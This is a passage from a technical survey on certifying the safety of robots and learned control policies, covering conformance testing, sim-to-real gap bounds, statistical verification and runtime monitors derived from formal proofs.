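The proof takes the parts in the order that signals pass through them. If the model of one part permits every output that the real part can produce, then the model of the next part receives every input that the real one can receive, so its reachable set also contains the real part's outputs. For feedback, the same argument applies one time step at a time.

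Lützow and colleagues tried this on a car brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit turns a commanded pressure into real pressure, which friction between pad and disc turns into braking torque. The researchers recorded eight runs at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. They fitted a small neural network with 18 ranges to the hydraulic unit, fitted a friction model with three ranges, and joined the two. The joined model predicted wider torque ranges than a single model of the whole brake but needed no extra fitting.

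Eight runs are far too few for a useful guarantee, as Lützow and colleagues acknowledge. With 21 ranges, the formula gives 1 − 21/9, which is below zero, and reaching 95% would take 419 runs. If they had known in advance that only four ranges would be larger than zero, the formula would have given 56% for the eight runs. All eight runs also used the same pressure command, so they contain no evidence about gentle braking.

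Another brake experiment shows how easily an update can break conformance. The researchers built one model of the whole brake from six of the runs, and its reachable set contained the measurements from the other two. They then doubled one setting in the pressure controller. In the next run, the measurements left the reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and the researchers had to widen the model's ranges.

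The theorem also depends on how software computes the joined model. In the proof, the second part's model receives every sequence that can be formed by choosing one of the first part's reachable outputs at each time step, including sequences the first model can't produce. If software simulates the joined model as a single system, the second part's model receives only sequences the first model can produce, which may not include the real one.

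Joining two reachset-conformant models can produce a model that is not reachset-conformant, as the pendulum example shows. The real pendulum goes from a to −a, while its reachset-conformant model stays on one side. When the pendulum is connected to a part that subtracts each angle from the previous one, the real output is 2a, but a simulation of the joined model always gives 0.

Lützow and colleagues wrote the joined brake model as a single system, but it avoids the problem because the torque at each step depends only on the pressure at that step. A part with memory, such as a filter or a speed estimator, can still have the problem. Engineers can then either feed the part every combination or require trace conformance, which means that the first model can produce the real sequence.

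For feedback, the theorem requires that the input at each step depend only on earlier outputs. Digital controllers often satisfy this, since they need time to compute. Closeness in time and value needs a stronger condition. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proves a *small-gain theorem* for it, which roughly requires that errors shrink each time they go around the loop. If each trip halves an error, a gap of 0.2 metres grows to at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4 metres. If each trip doubles it, the gap can grow without limit. Reachset conformance doesn't need this condition because the model's reachable sets can grow along with the errors. The guarantee remains true, but the sets may become too large to prove anything.

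### How coverage declines

The joined model can fail to cover a test case only if the model of at least one part fails to cover it. By the union bound, the parts' shares of uncovered cases therefore add up. If each part has five ranges and 500 test cases, the bound falls as follows:

| Number of parts | Expected coverage of the whole machine |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 99.0% |
| 5 | At least 95.0% |
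| 10 | At least 90.0% |
| 20 | At least 80.0% |
| 50 | At least 50.1% |

For ten parts, restoring 99% takes 4,999 test cases per part. The decline comes from the number of ranges, not from testing the parts separately. Fitting all 50 ranges at once, with 500 tests of the complete ten-part machine, gives the same 90%.

The inputs used to test each part must also come from the same distribution as the inputs it will receive inside the machine, a premise that is harder to satisfy. In the brake experiment, the researchers satisfied it easily by measuring both parts during the same runs, but they needed a complete brake to do this. A supplier who tests a brake alone has to guess which commands the robot's policy will give, and retraining the policy may change them.

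### What finite tests can show

A single reliable measurement outside the model's reachable set refutes reachset conformance, but no finite number of measurements can prove it. Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that engineers can check it only for the samples they have. This limit is the main objection to building conformant models from data. The statistical reply is to make a weaker claim, for example that the model covers at least 95% of new test cases. That can be enough for a requirement such as "at most 3% of deliveries end in a collision", but not for a set-based guarantee that the real robot never enters a region.

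Like any guarantee from the scenario approach, even the weaker claim covers only the distribution that the test cases came from. If engineers choose especially demanding manoeuvres, the coverage applies to those manoeuvres and not to ordinary deliveries. It may be too pessimistic for ordinary deliveries, or too optimistic if they include situations that the engineers didn't think of.

The claim is also about measurements, which may differ from the true values. If the robot's distance sensor always reads 0.1 metres too high, a model that fits its readings perfectly will show 0.5 metres of clearance when the true distance is 0.4. The guarantee based on the KUKA data doesn't cover short jolts, because rapid changes were filtered out of the data first.

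Finally, the claim covers only runs of a fixed length. The pendulum's test cases lasted half a second, and a ten-minute delivery contains 1,200 such periods. If the model fails to cover 1% of them, the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole trip. To cover 97% of trips under this bound, the model can miss at most 0.0025% of the periods, which takes about 200,000 test cases with five ranges. If each test case is a whole trip, 166 are enough for an expected coverage of 97%. But uncertainty usually accumulates over ten minutes, and the reachable sets may become so large that they overlap every obstacle.

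The software that computes reachable sets can also weaken the guarantee. A measurement may lie inside the enlarged set that a program computes but outside the exact one. If engineers established conformance with that program and used a more precise one for verification, the proof could leave out behaviour they had recorded. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification program to be at least as conservative as the one used to establish conformance.

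### Searching for a mismatch

Random tests estimate how common mismatches are but are poor at finding rare ones. Abbas and colleagues search for them deliberately, using a method called *falsification*. They run the model and the implementation with the same starting conditions and inputs, then compute a *robustness* value for the resulting traces. A positive value means the traces are close enough, and its size is how much further apart they could be. If the permitted gap is 0.2 metres and the actual gap is 0.15, the robustness is 0.05. A negative value means the model and implementation don't conform.

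An optimisation program then changes the inputs to minimise the robustness, and stops when it becomes negative. A search that only moves to neighbouring inputs with lower robustness can get stuck where every small change raises it, even though a mismatch exists elsewhere. Abbas and colleagues therefore use methods such as *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse input to explore further. The search doesn't require knowing how the implementation works inside. One of their examples is an engine's fuel controller, whose implementation contains look-up tables that the model replaces with polynomials. The only input to vary is the throttle position.

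Repeating the search with different limits gives an estimate of the smallest ε for each τ. Engineers can then choose the pair that leaves the largest margin. If both (0.1 s, 0.2 m) and (0.05 s, 0.25 m) hold for the delivery robot, the first is better for a fixed obstacle, because it takes up 0.2 metres of clearance instead of 0.25. The second is better for an obstacle moving at 2 m/s, because it takes up 0.35 metres instead of 0.4.

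A search can prove that a mismatch exists, but not that there is none. The probability that simulated annealing finds an existing mismatch approaches 100% as the search continues, but this doesn't establish the probability for a search that stops after an hour. The program also tries only inputs described by a limited number of parameters, so it can miss a mismatch that needs a more complicated input.

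Engineers can combine random tests with a search for cases the model doesn't cover, but only the random tests count toward n, because the cases found by searching don't come from the distribution of ordinary use. Engineers can still widen the model's ranges to cover those cases. The coverage bound from the random tests remains valid as long as no range becomes narrower.

A search may need thousands of runs, and it is designed to find the inputs under which the robot behaves least predictably. Engineers will therefore usually run it on a detailed simulator instead of the real robot, and then they have to add the gap between the simulator and the robot to the result.

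## Certifying a learned policy with uncertain sensors and dynamics

Engineers usually train a neural policy in a simulator and then verify it in the same simulator. If the simulator has an error, the policy may learn to depend on it, and verification can't reveal the problem. To certify the policy for a real machine, engineers need to bound the errors in the sensors and the dynamics model, and then show that both bounds hold outside the simulator.

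### Modelling a camera's mistakes

Nobody can write an equation for every image a camera might produce on a street. Even the racing car, which was verified with a formula for each lidar ray, crashed near reflective surfaces. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) model only how often a perception network gives the right answer in each situation, not the images themselves.

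Their example is a car approaching a stationary obstacle. At each time step, a neural network processes the camera image and outputs either "obstacle" or "no obstacle", and a controller brakes accordingly. The researchers split this system into two models. One covers the controller and the car's motion, and permits every next state that the equations of motion allow. The other gives the probability of a detection at each distance, as an interval MDP. They build it in three steps:

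1. Divide the distances into bins, such as 30 to 40 metres.
2. Count the detections in each bin and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability, sharing the permitted error equally among the bins.
3. Widen each interval to allow for differences within the bin.

Without step 3, an interval covers only the average detection probability over its bin. Suppose the network detects the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% of the time at 40 metres. With enough data, the interval shrinks to a narrow range around 50%, which is wrong at both ends of the bin. To estimate how much the probability varies within a bin, Cleaveland and colleagues use all the data to fit a *logistic regression*, an S-shaped curve that relates distance to detection probability. They then widen the interval at each end by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin.

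A model of the whole system is *conservative* here if its lowest probability of staying safe is no higher than the real system's. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their model is conservative, with the chosen confidence, if the model of the controller and the motion permits everything the real car can do and the widening in step 3 is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. Then each interval contains every detection probability in its bin, so the interval MDP's worst case is no safer than the real system.

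Earlier perception models lacked at least one part of this argument. Some, including one by four of the same five researchers, used the observed detection frequency as if it were the exact probability. Another used confidence intervals but ignored the variation within bins. The conservatism of these models therefore had to be assumed.

The size of the bins involves a trade-off. Suppose testers have 100 images for every metre of distance, and the true detection probability at x metres is 1/(1 + e^((x − 35)/10)), which gives the 62% and 38% above. For a bin centred on 35 metres, a 99% interval extends this far on each side of the observed frequency, if that frequency is 0.5:

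| Bin width | Images | Statistical error | Widening in step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.245 | 0.286 |
| 2 m | 200 | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 m | 50 | 0.185 | 0.012 | 0.197 |

Large bins need more widening, and small bins contain too few images.

### Emergency braking in a simulator

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on emergency braking. The car starts 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s and, to meet the specification, must never get within five metres of it. The controller brakes only in time steps when the network detects the obstacle, and it brakes lightly or fully depending on the time to collision and the braking distance.

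In the first case study, random detections that followed the formula above replaced the network, so the true probabilities were known. The full method's safety range contained the observed safety rate at every bin width tested. Without step 3, the range contained it only when the bins were very small. Applying only 70% of the widening also worked, which suggests the full amount is somewhat more than needed.

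The second case study used a real object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The researchers drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and collected 181,000 detection results. They then ran the braking system 500 times. The car hit the Prius in 330 of those runs, which puts the true collision probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

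| Perception model | Did its range contain the observed safety rate? |
|---|---|
| Full method | At every bin width |
| No widening within bins | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Not with small bins |
| Observed frequencies treated as exact | Never |

The third row shows why the researchers use the logistic curve only for the widening. The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, but the real detector may not follow a logistic curve at all.

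The full method succeeded partly because its ranges are wide, since a range from 0 to 1 would also have contained the right answer every time. The second condition of the theorem also remains an assumption, though Cleaveland and colleagues report that it largely held in their case studies. They leave the theory to future work. A logistic curve only rises or only falls with distance, so it can't represent a sudden drop in detection where a tree casts a shadow across the obstacle.

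The model also doesn't account for mistakes that persist from one image to the next. It assumes the chance of a detection depends only on the distance, so it treats successive images as independent once the distance is known. The confidence intervals likewise treat the 181,000 results as independent, although they came from only 500 runs, or about 360 results per run.

Such an assumption can determine whether the delivery robot passes verification. Suppose the robot has a pedestrian in its path at one step in 50. It takes three images before it is too late to brake, and misses the pedestrian in each image with probability 0.4. If the misses are independent, the collision probability per step is 0.02 × 0.4³ = 0.00128. With the usual arrival probability of 0.099, 1.3% of deliveries end in a collision, and the robot meets the 3% requirement. If the misses always occur together, for example because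 low sun spoils all three images, the collision probability per step is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. Then 7.5% of deliveries end in a collision, and the robot fails the requirement. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, so testers should also measure how often misses occur in a row.

### Bounding the gap at every state and input

Errors in the dynamics need a different treatment. Engineers often design a controller on a simple model, in which the next position is just the present position plus speed times time, and then try it in a detailed simulator with friction, slipping wheels and motor delays. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, measure the difference between the two. Let f(x, u) be the simple model's next state after input u in state x, and g(x, u) the simulator's. A *simulation-gap function* γ satisfies

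|g(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state and input, with a separate γ for each coordinate of the state.

The simulator's next state is then always the simple model's next state plus an error of at most γ. Engineers can treat that error as a disturbance with a known limit and use existing methods to design a controller that tolerates it. Because γ depends on the state and input, it can be large for sharp turns, where wheels slip, and small for slow, straight driving. A constant bound would have to be as large as the worst-case error everywhere.

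Sangeerth and Jagtap run both the model and the simulator from a fine grid of states and inputs, then train a neural network whose output is at least as large as the gap between the two at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they need a limit on how quickly the gap can change. If the gap is 3 centimetres at one point and changes by at most 20 centimetres per metre, it is at most 4 centimetres at a point 5 centimetres away. They also need to account for the network's slope, because its output may be lower between grid points than on them. The final γ is the network's output plus a constant that covers both the possible rise in the gap and the possible drop in the output.

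Sangeerth and Jagtap tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that could move in any direction. With a controller designed on the simple model alone, the robot hit an obstacle in the Gazebo simulator. With a controller that allowed for the gap between the model and the simulator, it reached its target. But the safety margin was large. With the constants they report, the correction for unseen points is about 0.2 metres per step, and the robot can move at most 0.3 metres along either axis in that time.

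Sangeerth and Jagtap use samples to estimate the limit on how fast the gap changes, and those samples can miss an abrupt change, such as a wheel hitting a kerb. The norm bound in Gaussian process regression has the same weakness.

### Simulators that include randomness

Detailed simulators often add random sensor noise and motor errors, so the same input from the same state can lead to different results. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller from their earlier work, which had assumed a simulator without randomness. They ran it 1,000 times from one starting point in Gazebo, and the simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, collided in 44 runs.

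Their new gap function bounds the difference between the simple model's next state and the *average* next state in the simulator. They estimate that average from 1,000 repetitions at each sampled state and input, and add an allowance for sampling error. A controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. By the formula for a test without failures, the collision probability from that point is below 0.46% with 99% confidence.

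The theorem itself gives a much weaker guarantee. With a stated probability of 95.95%, the *expected* trajectory avoids the obstacles, but individual runs may still hit them. For example, a robot whose average path stays half a metre from the kerb can still drop into the road if single runs stray 0.6 metres from that average. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to extend the guarantee to the actual trajectory.

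The figure of 95.95% is also doubtful. The proof bounds the sampling error for one state-input pair at a time, but the controller relies on the bound holding at all sampled pairs at once. A union bound would have to divide the allowed failure probability among all those pairs, but the calculation divides it only among the robot's three coordinates.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The gap in position is up to about 0.11 metres per step, but the TurtleBot can move only 0.01 metres per step. No controller can guarantee reaching a target against a disturbance 11 times as large as the robot's movement. Covering the stated region at the stated spacing would take at least 4.9 million states. Running each of 441 inputs 1,000 times from every state would take more than two trillion runs, or almost 70 million per second during the reported 8.7 hours of data collection. The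 count of 0 collisions in 1,000 runs is therefore better evidence than the certificate.

### From the simulator to the world

A gap function compares a model with a simulator, so even a perfect one would not show how a real robot behaves. Engineers still have to add the gap between the simulator and the real world, which the methods above don't measure.

For example, the delivery robot's simple model may predict a stopping distance of 1 metre, while the simulator always gives at most 1.2 metres. Engineers who allow 1.3 metres have covered the difference. But if wet leaves add 0.4 metres that the simulator leaves out, the robot could need 1.6 metres and hit an obstacle. Both gap-function papers make their claims about real machines conditional on the simulator closely resembling reality, and neither includes a test on a real machine.

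Measuring the gap between the simulator and the world the same way isn't feasible. A program can place a simulated robot in any state, with any speed and angle, and repeat the step a thousand times, but a physical robot has to drive or fly into each state first, and it wears out. The conformance methods described earlier are more suitable because they use ordinary recorded trips, but their guarantee holds only for most trips like the recorded ones.

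### Transferring a certificate from a simpler system

Engineers can also prove safety for a simple system and transfer the proof to a complicated one. Many such proofs use a *control barrier function* b, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep b from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero along with b. Suppose b is a robot's distance from an obstacle minus 0.5 metres, and the limit is b per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1 m/s when b is 1 metre, but only 0.2 m/s when b is 0.2 metres, so it never gets closer than 0.5 metres.

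Finding such a function is fairly easy for a point that can accelerate in any direction, and much harder for a quadrotor, which has to tilt before it can move sideways. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, start from a function b₁ for the simple system. For each state x of the complicated system, they find the closest state of the simple one, Π(x), and measure the remaining mismatch V. The transferred function is

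b₂(x) = b₁(Π(x)) − φ(V),

where φ(V) is a safety margin that grows with the mismatch.

The margin has to satisfy a condition. Let α(V) be the rate at which the mismatch shrinks under suitable control, β the function that limits how fast b₁ may fall, and r(V) the effect of any remaining difference in the dynamics. Then φ must satisfy

φ′(V)α(V) ≥ β(φ(V)) + r(V).

The left side is the rate at which the margin shrinks as the two systems get closer. It must be large enough to offset the two terms on the right, which can reduce b₂. In operation, a *safety filter* computes the command closest to the planned one that keeps b₂ from falling too fast.

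Bousias and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying among spherical obstacles. The planned path led through some of them, and the filter steered the quadrotor around them. This shows that the filter can work when no correction for mismatch is needed, but it doesn't test the margin. The closest simple state has exactly the same position and velocity as the quadrotor, so V and φ(V) are both zero. The difference in dynamics is also zero in this example.

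The theory has two further limits for real machines. It requires r(V) to be zero when V is zero, so it doesn't cover a steady wind that pushes the quadrotor off course even when the two states match. The proof also assumes that the simple system's safety condition holds for every command, but a barrier function guarantees only that some safe command exists. A quadrotor can produce thrust only along its own axis, so it may be unable to produce the safe acceleration in time.

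### Verified policies on real machines

Two 2026 papers by overlapping teams report running verified policies outside simulation. Both use a *cartpole* (a cart on a rail that balances an upright pole) and a quadrotor. The teams verify the policies statistically, by running many simulations with random starting states and, in most cases, random disturbances.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train each policy with an *evolution strategy*, which makes random changes to the network's weights and moves towards the changes that work best. The verification program then looks for failures. If it finds none, 459 runs are enough to certify with 99% confidence that the policy breaks a safety limit, or falls below a stated performance level, in at most 1% of scenarios. If it finds a failure, the training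 program adds that scenario to its examples, retrains the policy and starts a new test. If the policy passes, the training program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process.

Repeated testing weakens the stated confidence, just as restarting a count after every collision does. Curcio and colleagues do not describe dividing the permitted error among the attempts.

In simulation, the certified regions grew to 6.14 times the size of the mathematically certified starting region for the cartpole and 224 times for the quadrotor. If these figures refer to volume, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension on average, since the cartpole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12. Policies from four standard reinforcement-learning methods failed verification. Even in the smaller regions, they broke safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of cartpole scenarios and 5.3% to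 47.6% of quadrotor scenarios.

The main hardware comparison included only three controllers: a linear controller with a mathematical certificate based on a simplified model, a policy trained without noise, and a policy trained with 5% sensor noise and 1% motor noise. On the real cartpole, tested from three starting positions with and without a strong fan, the noise-trained policy settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. The policy trained without noise took 14 to 20 seconds, although it had passed the same kind of verification. On the real quadrotor, the noise-trained policy followed the course most accurately. The linear controller failed when the fan was on, which Curcio and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between its model and the hardware.

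Curcio and colleagues also tested policies from the first stage of training, which had passed verification only for the smallest region. One of the two failed to balance the pole, and neither completed the quadrotor course in Gazebo, a different simulator from the one used for verification. They conclude that a large certified region is essential for transfer and can serve as a measure of readiness. But the later policies had also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the region from the effect of the extra training.

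Results published two months later are evidence against using the region as a measure. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest networks that still pass verification, trying two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. They compared reinforcement learning with the evolution strategy, each with and without a *residual* design, in which the network only adds corrections to a fixed linear controller. For each method, they trained 20 policies, covering five network sizes for each machine at both 50 and 100 commands per second. They ran the best verified policy of each kind on the real machine.

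| Method | Policies verified | Real cartpole | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 20 | Severely unstable at 100 commands per second | None verified |
| Reinforcement learning, residual | 5 of 20 | Persistent oscillations, worse at 100 | None verified |
| Evolution strategy | 17 of 20 | Stable at both rates | Completed the course |
| Evolution strategy, residual | 20 of 20 | Slight oscillations at 50, sustained at 100 | Crashed at both rates |

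The method with the best verification record crashed the real quadrotor. Compared with the plain evolution strategy, it had larger certified regions for the quadrotor on average and higher guaranteed performance, and it flew better in the Gazebo simulator with the manufacturer's model of the drone. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the fixed linear controller, which depends on an approximate model and performs badly when the real machine differs from it.

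The noise in training and verification was random and averaged zero, so it didn't prepare the policy for constant errors. If each motor command is off by an independent random error of about 1%, the average error over 100 commands is only about 0.1%, whereas for a motor that is always 1% too weak it is still 1%. Verifying the residual design against constant errors, such as a wrong mass or a weak motor, would test it better.

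Small networks remove some of the mismatches listed earlier. Cao and colleagues' policies need only 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory, so engineers don't have to invalidate the certificate by quantising them after verification. On a small test processor, each decision took 10 to 259 microseconds, with timing jitter below 25 nanoseconds. Computation delay was therefore at most 2.6% of the time between commands.

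Neither paper reports the number of hardware trials or their failure rate, so the results can't confirm the 1% figure on the real machines. Confirming it would take 459 real runs from randomly chosen starting states without a failure. Three successful flights would show only that the crash probability is below 78%, at 99% confidence. The experiments also don't show whether verification makes hardware safer, because no policy that had failed verification ran on the real machines for comparison. They do show that a verified policy can crash because of a single wrong model inside the controller.

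### Stopping when the dynamics have changed

If engineers expect the dynamics to differ from those in training, they can let the policy stop when it has no good basis for its next action. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this for policies that imitate an expert. The learner receives the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the same expert's states from the new one. For the delivery robot, the data could be full logs of a human operator driving on dry sidewalks, plus position tracks without steering commands from an icy city.

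Many policies may fit the training recordings equally well but produce different actions on icy corners. Goel and colleagues choose one of them to drive and a small set of others as *validators*. At each step, the program compares their actions in the current state, and the robot stops the first time any validator disagrees with the chosen policy.

A small set of validators is enough because of a symmetry argument. Suppose someone draws 20 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1/21. The real expert isn't a random draw, but the minimax theorem from game theory extends the result. There is a way to pick the validators at random so that, for any policy that fits the recordings, they stop too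 late on only a small share of the new tracks. The number of validators depends on that share, not on the length of the trip.

The method gives two guarantees:

- In the training environment, the policy rarely stops.
- In the new environment, the policy's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's cost up to the same stopping point by at most a small amount ε.

For deterministic policies with a fixed limit on the total cost of a trip, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as ln(N)/ε², where N is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates and ε = 0.01, this is about 138,000 recordings before constant factors. Checking each step separately is simpler but multiplies the number of recordings needed by the square of the number of steps.

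Unlike interval and gap functions, these guarantees allow any change in the dynamics, but they leave out several things that matter for safety. They compare the policy with the expert, so if the expert is reckless, the policy will be too. They don't limit how often the robot stops in the new environment, and a robot that always stops there satisfies the second guarantee. They also exclude costs incurred after the robot stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls over safely in a blizzard, but the theory doesn't show that it can. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road is in more danger than one that continues. Engineers would have to verify a separate stopping manoeuvre under the new dynamics.

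The guarantee also has a practical limit because it requires tracks from the new environment. If no one has yet recorded an expert driving on the ice, the guarantee doesn't apply there.

### What certifiers ask of simulation

Vehicle regulators already accept some evidence from simulations, provided the manufacturer supports it. *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, an annex to the British version of the EU's vehicle-approval rules, requires the manufacturer to supply a mathematical model that reflects the complexity of the vehicle or part in relation to the legal requirement. The description of a virtual test must cover its purpose, the structure of the model, boundary conditions, assumed loads, calculation, assessment and documentation.

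The rules for automated driving are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, includes a part on "credibility assessment" for simulation tools and requires documentation for each component of the assessment. According to a recital, authorities need criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains". A UN regulation on driver assistance systems, where a human stays responsible at all times, lists credibility principles for simulation alongside specifications for physical tests. For automated driving systems, *ADS* (2024), a July 2024 proposal from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), would turn earlier guidelines on simulation credibility into provisions for a planned UN regulation and a global technical regulation.

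In the three-premise argument, a credibility assessment concerns fit. It requires evidence that the simulation represents the vehicle well enough for its intended use.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers and has no legal power, shows how an outside body can check such evidence. Under its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), the manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests and documents the model and sensors. It then submits simulated results for a grid of test situations. Euro NCAP picks some of these at random, obtains the simulated data for them and repeats them with a real car.

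Random selection prevents the manufacturer from preparing only the situations that it expects the testers to check. The check can reveal more when testers repeat more situations. If 10% of a large grid's predictions are wrong, ten random tests have only a 65% chance of finding at least one error. The check covers only situations on the grid, so it can miss hazards on the road that nobody included. The EU regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to report specified occurrences after their vehicles enter service.

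## Checking the model while the system runs

Reports of that kind arrive only after something has gone wrong. A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether the measurements still fit the model, can react sooner. The proof covers every behaviour that the model permits, so if each observed step is one of those behaviours, the run so far must be safe. Engineers then have to detect a mismatch in time, rather than show in advance that the deployed system will always fit its model.

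### Turning a proof into a check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors automatically from a verified model. Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. It contains x litres and can hold m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures x and sets a flow of f litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. The model permits any flow that satisfies

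−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

because a faster inflow could overfill the tank before the next decision. The method has four steps:

1. Prove offline that the model is safe. Let α be one round, in which the controller picks a flow and the water level then changes at that rate, and let α* be any number of rounds. In the notation used earlier for the bouncing ball, the theorem is 0 ≤ x ≤ m → [α*](0 ≤ x ≤ m).
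2. State what it means for two successive measurements to fit the model. The formula ⟨α⟩Q means that at least one run of α ends in a state where Q holds. Let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the later values of the water, the flow and the time since the last decision. The condition is ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺), which means that some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the later one.
3. Use a theorem prover to reduce this condition to arithmetic.
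4. Evaluate the arithmetic during operation, each time new measurements arrive.

In step 3, the prover first replaces "any number of rounds" with a single round, which is stricter and therefore safe. The controller's free choice becomes "there is some permitted f", and the prover fills in the observed flow, f⁺. It then replaces the differential equation with its solution, x + ft. The amount of water must never be negative during the round, and since it changes at a constant rate, checking the start and the end is enough. The result is

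−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

Nobody can prove these conditions in advance, because they depend on future measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) applies the method to a rule for safe distances between cars. It explains that a computer can finish the proof at runtime by plugging in the measured values. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula, whereas proving such formulas in general can take doubly exponential time.

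Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller must decide at least every two seconds. The highest permitted flow is then 0.5 litres per second.

| Observation | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Flow 0.4, and 9.8 litres after 2 seconds | Passes |
| Flow 0.7 | Fails, because the tank could reach 10.4 litres |
| Flow 0.4, and 9.9 litres after 2 seconds | Fails, because the model predicts 9.8 |
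| Flow 0.4, and 10.2 litres after 3 seconds | Fails, because the next decision came too late |

In the second and third cases, the check fails before the tank overflows. A monitor that only compared the water level with the limit would raise the alarm after the overflow.

Mitsch and Platzer proved that the latest state is safe if the first state satisfies the offline proof's starting condition, every pair of successive states passes the check, and quantities the model treats as fixed, such as the size of the tank, don't change. Each passed check means that the model can go from one state to the next, so by repeating its rounds it can go from the first state to the latest. The offline proof covers every state that the model can reach in this way.

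The monitor is also a program, so rounding can affect it. Mitsch and Platzer therefore evaluate the formula with interval arithmetic, which may cause false alarms but never lets a violation pass. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) go further in *VeriPhy*, using several theorem provers to produce verified executable programs, which they tested on ordinary robot hardware.

### Alarms without danger

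A failed check shows that the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. Platzer gives a monitor for the bouncing ball with damping coefficient c = 1. If x is the height, v the upward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the monitor requires

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²,

together with x ≥ 0 and one of two conditions: either x⁺ > 0 and v⁺ ≤ v, or x⁺ = 0 and v⁺ ≥ −v. The equation expresses conservation of energy.

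Let g be 10 m/s². At one check, the ball is 4 metres up and falling, with v² = 20. At the next check, it has just bounced. A perfect ball leaves the ground at 10 m/s, and both sides of the equation equal −80. A real ball that keeps 80% of its speed leaves at 8 m/s, so the right-hand side is 20 − 64 = −44 and the check fails, even though the real ball still satisfies the specification.

The more general model allows every c from 0 to 1, so the check after a bounce only requires (v⁺)² ≤ v² + 2gx. The real ball passes because (v⁺)² is 64 and v² + 2gx is 100.

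### Decisions and physics

Mitsch and Platzer separate three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a decision takes effect | The verified controller could have made the same decision |
| Model monitor | After new measurements arrive | Some run of the whole model explains the change |
| Prediction monitor | Before a decision takes effect | No deviation within a stated limit can make the system unsafe before the next check |

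If a decision fails the controller monitor's check, the software discards it and substitutes one that the proof covers. It does this whether the bad decision came from poor training, quantisation, a rounding error or a hidden trigger in the network. Engineers can therefore use a learned policy without verifying it, provided they verify a simpler set of permitted actions. This matters for large policies. According to Platzer, writing out the policy of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X inside a model would have taken about half a trillion cases.

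A model monitor can't undo what it detects, such as a skid, though software can cancel a command to accelerate. Platzer points out in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* that physics has no source code, so engineers can only observe it and compare it with the model.

Engineers can add a controller monitor after training or use it during training. If they add it afterward, the policy may perform poorly because it has never had its actions overruled. A policy trained with the monitor can learn which actions it rejects, and Platzer reports that these early warnings speed up learning considerably, but the policy may come to rely on the monitor. Platzer also describes a method for handling several candidate models, such as one for a dry street and one for an icy street. The machine takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining models, and drops a model when its predictions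 fail. This works only if at least one candidate is right.

### What a monitor needs in order to protect anyone

The monitor needs a measurement of every relevant quantity that the model changes. For a wheeled robot, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists these as the robot's position, speed, rotation, acceleration, orientation and path, and the obstacle's position. If the lidar reports open space where there is a glass door, the policy and the monitor receive the same wrong measurement, and the check passes.

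The checks must also come often enough. In Mitsch and colleagues' model, the robot may accelerate or choose a new path only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is more than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, V the maximum speed of any obstacle, b the robot's braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between checks. The first two terms cover the distance the robot and the obstacle travel while the robot brakes. The last term covers what may happen before the next check.

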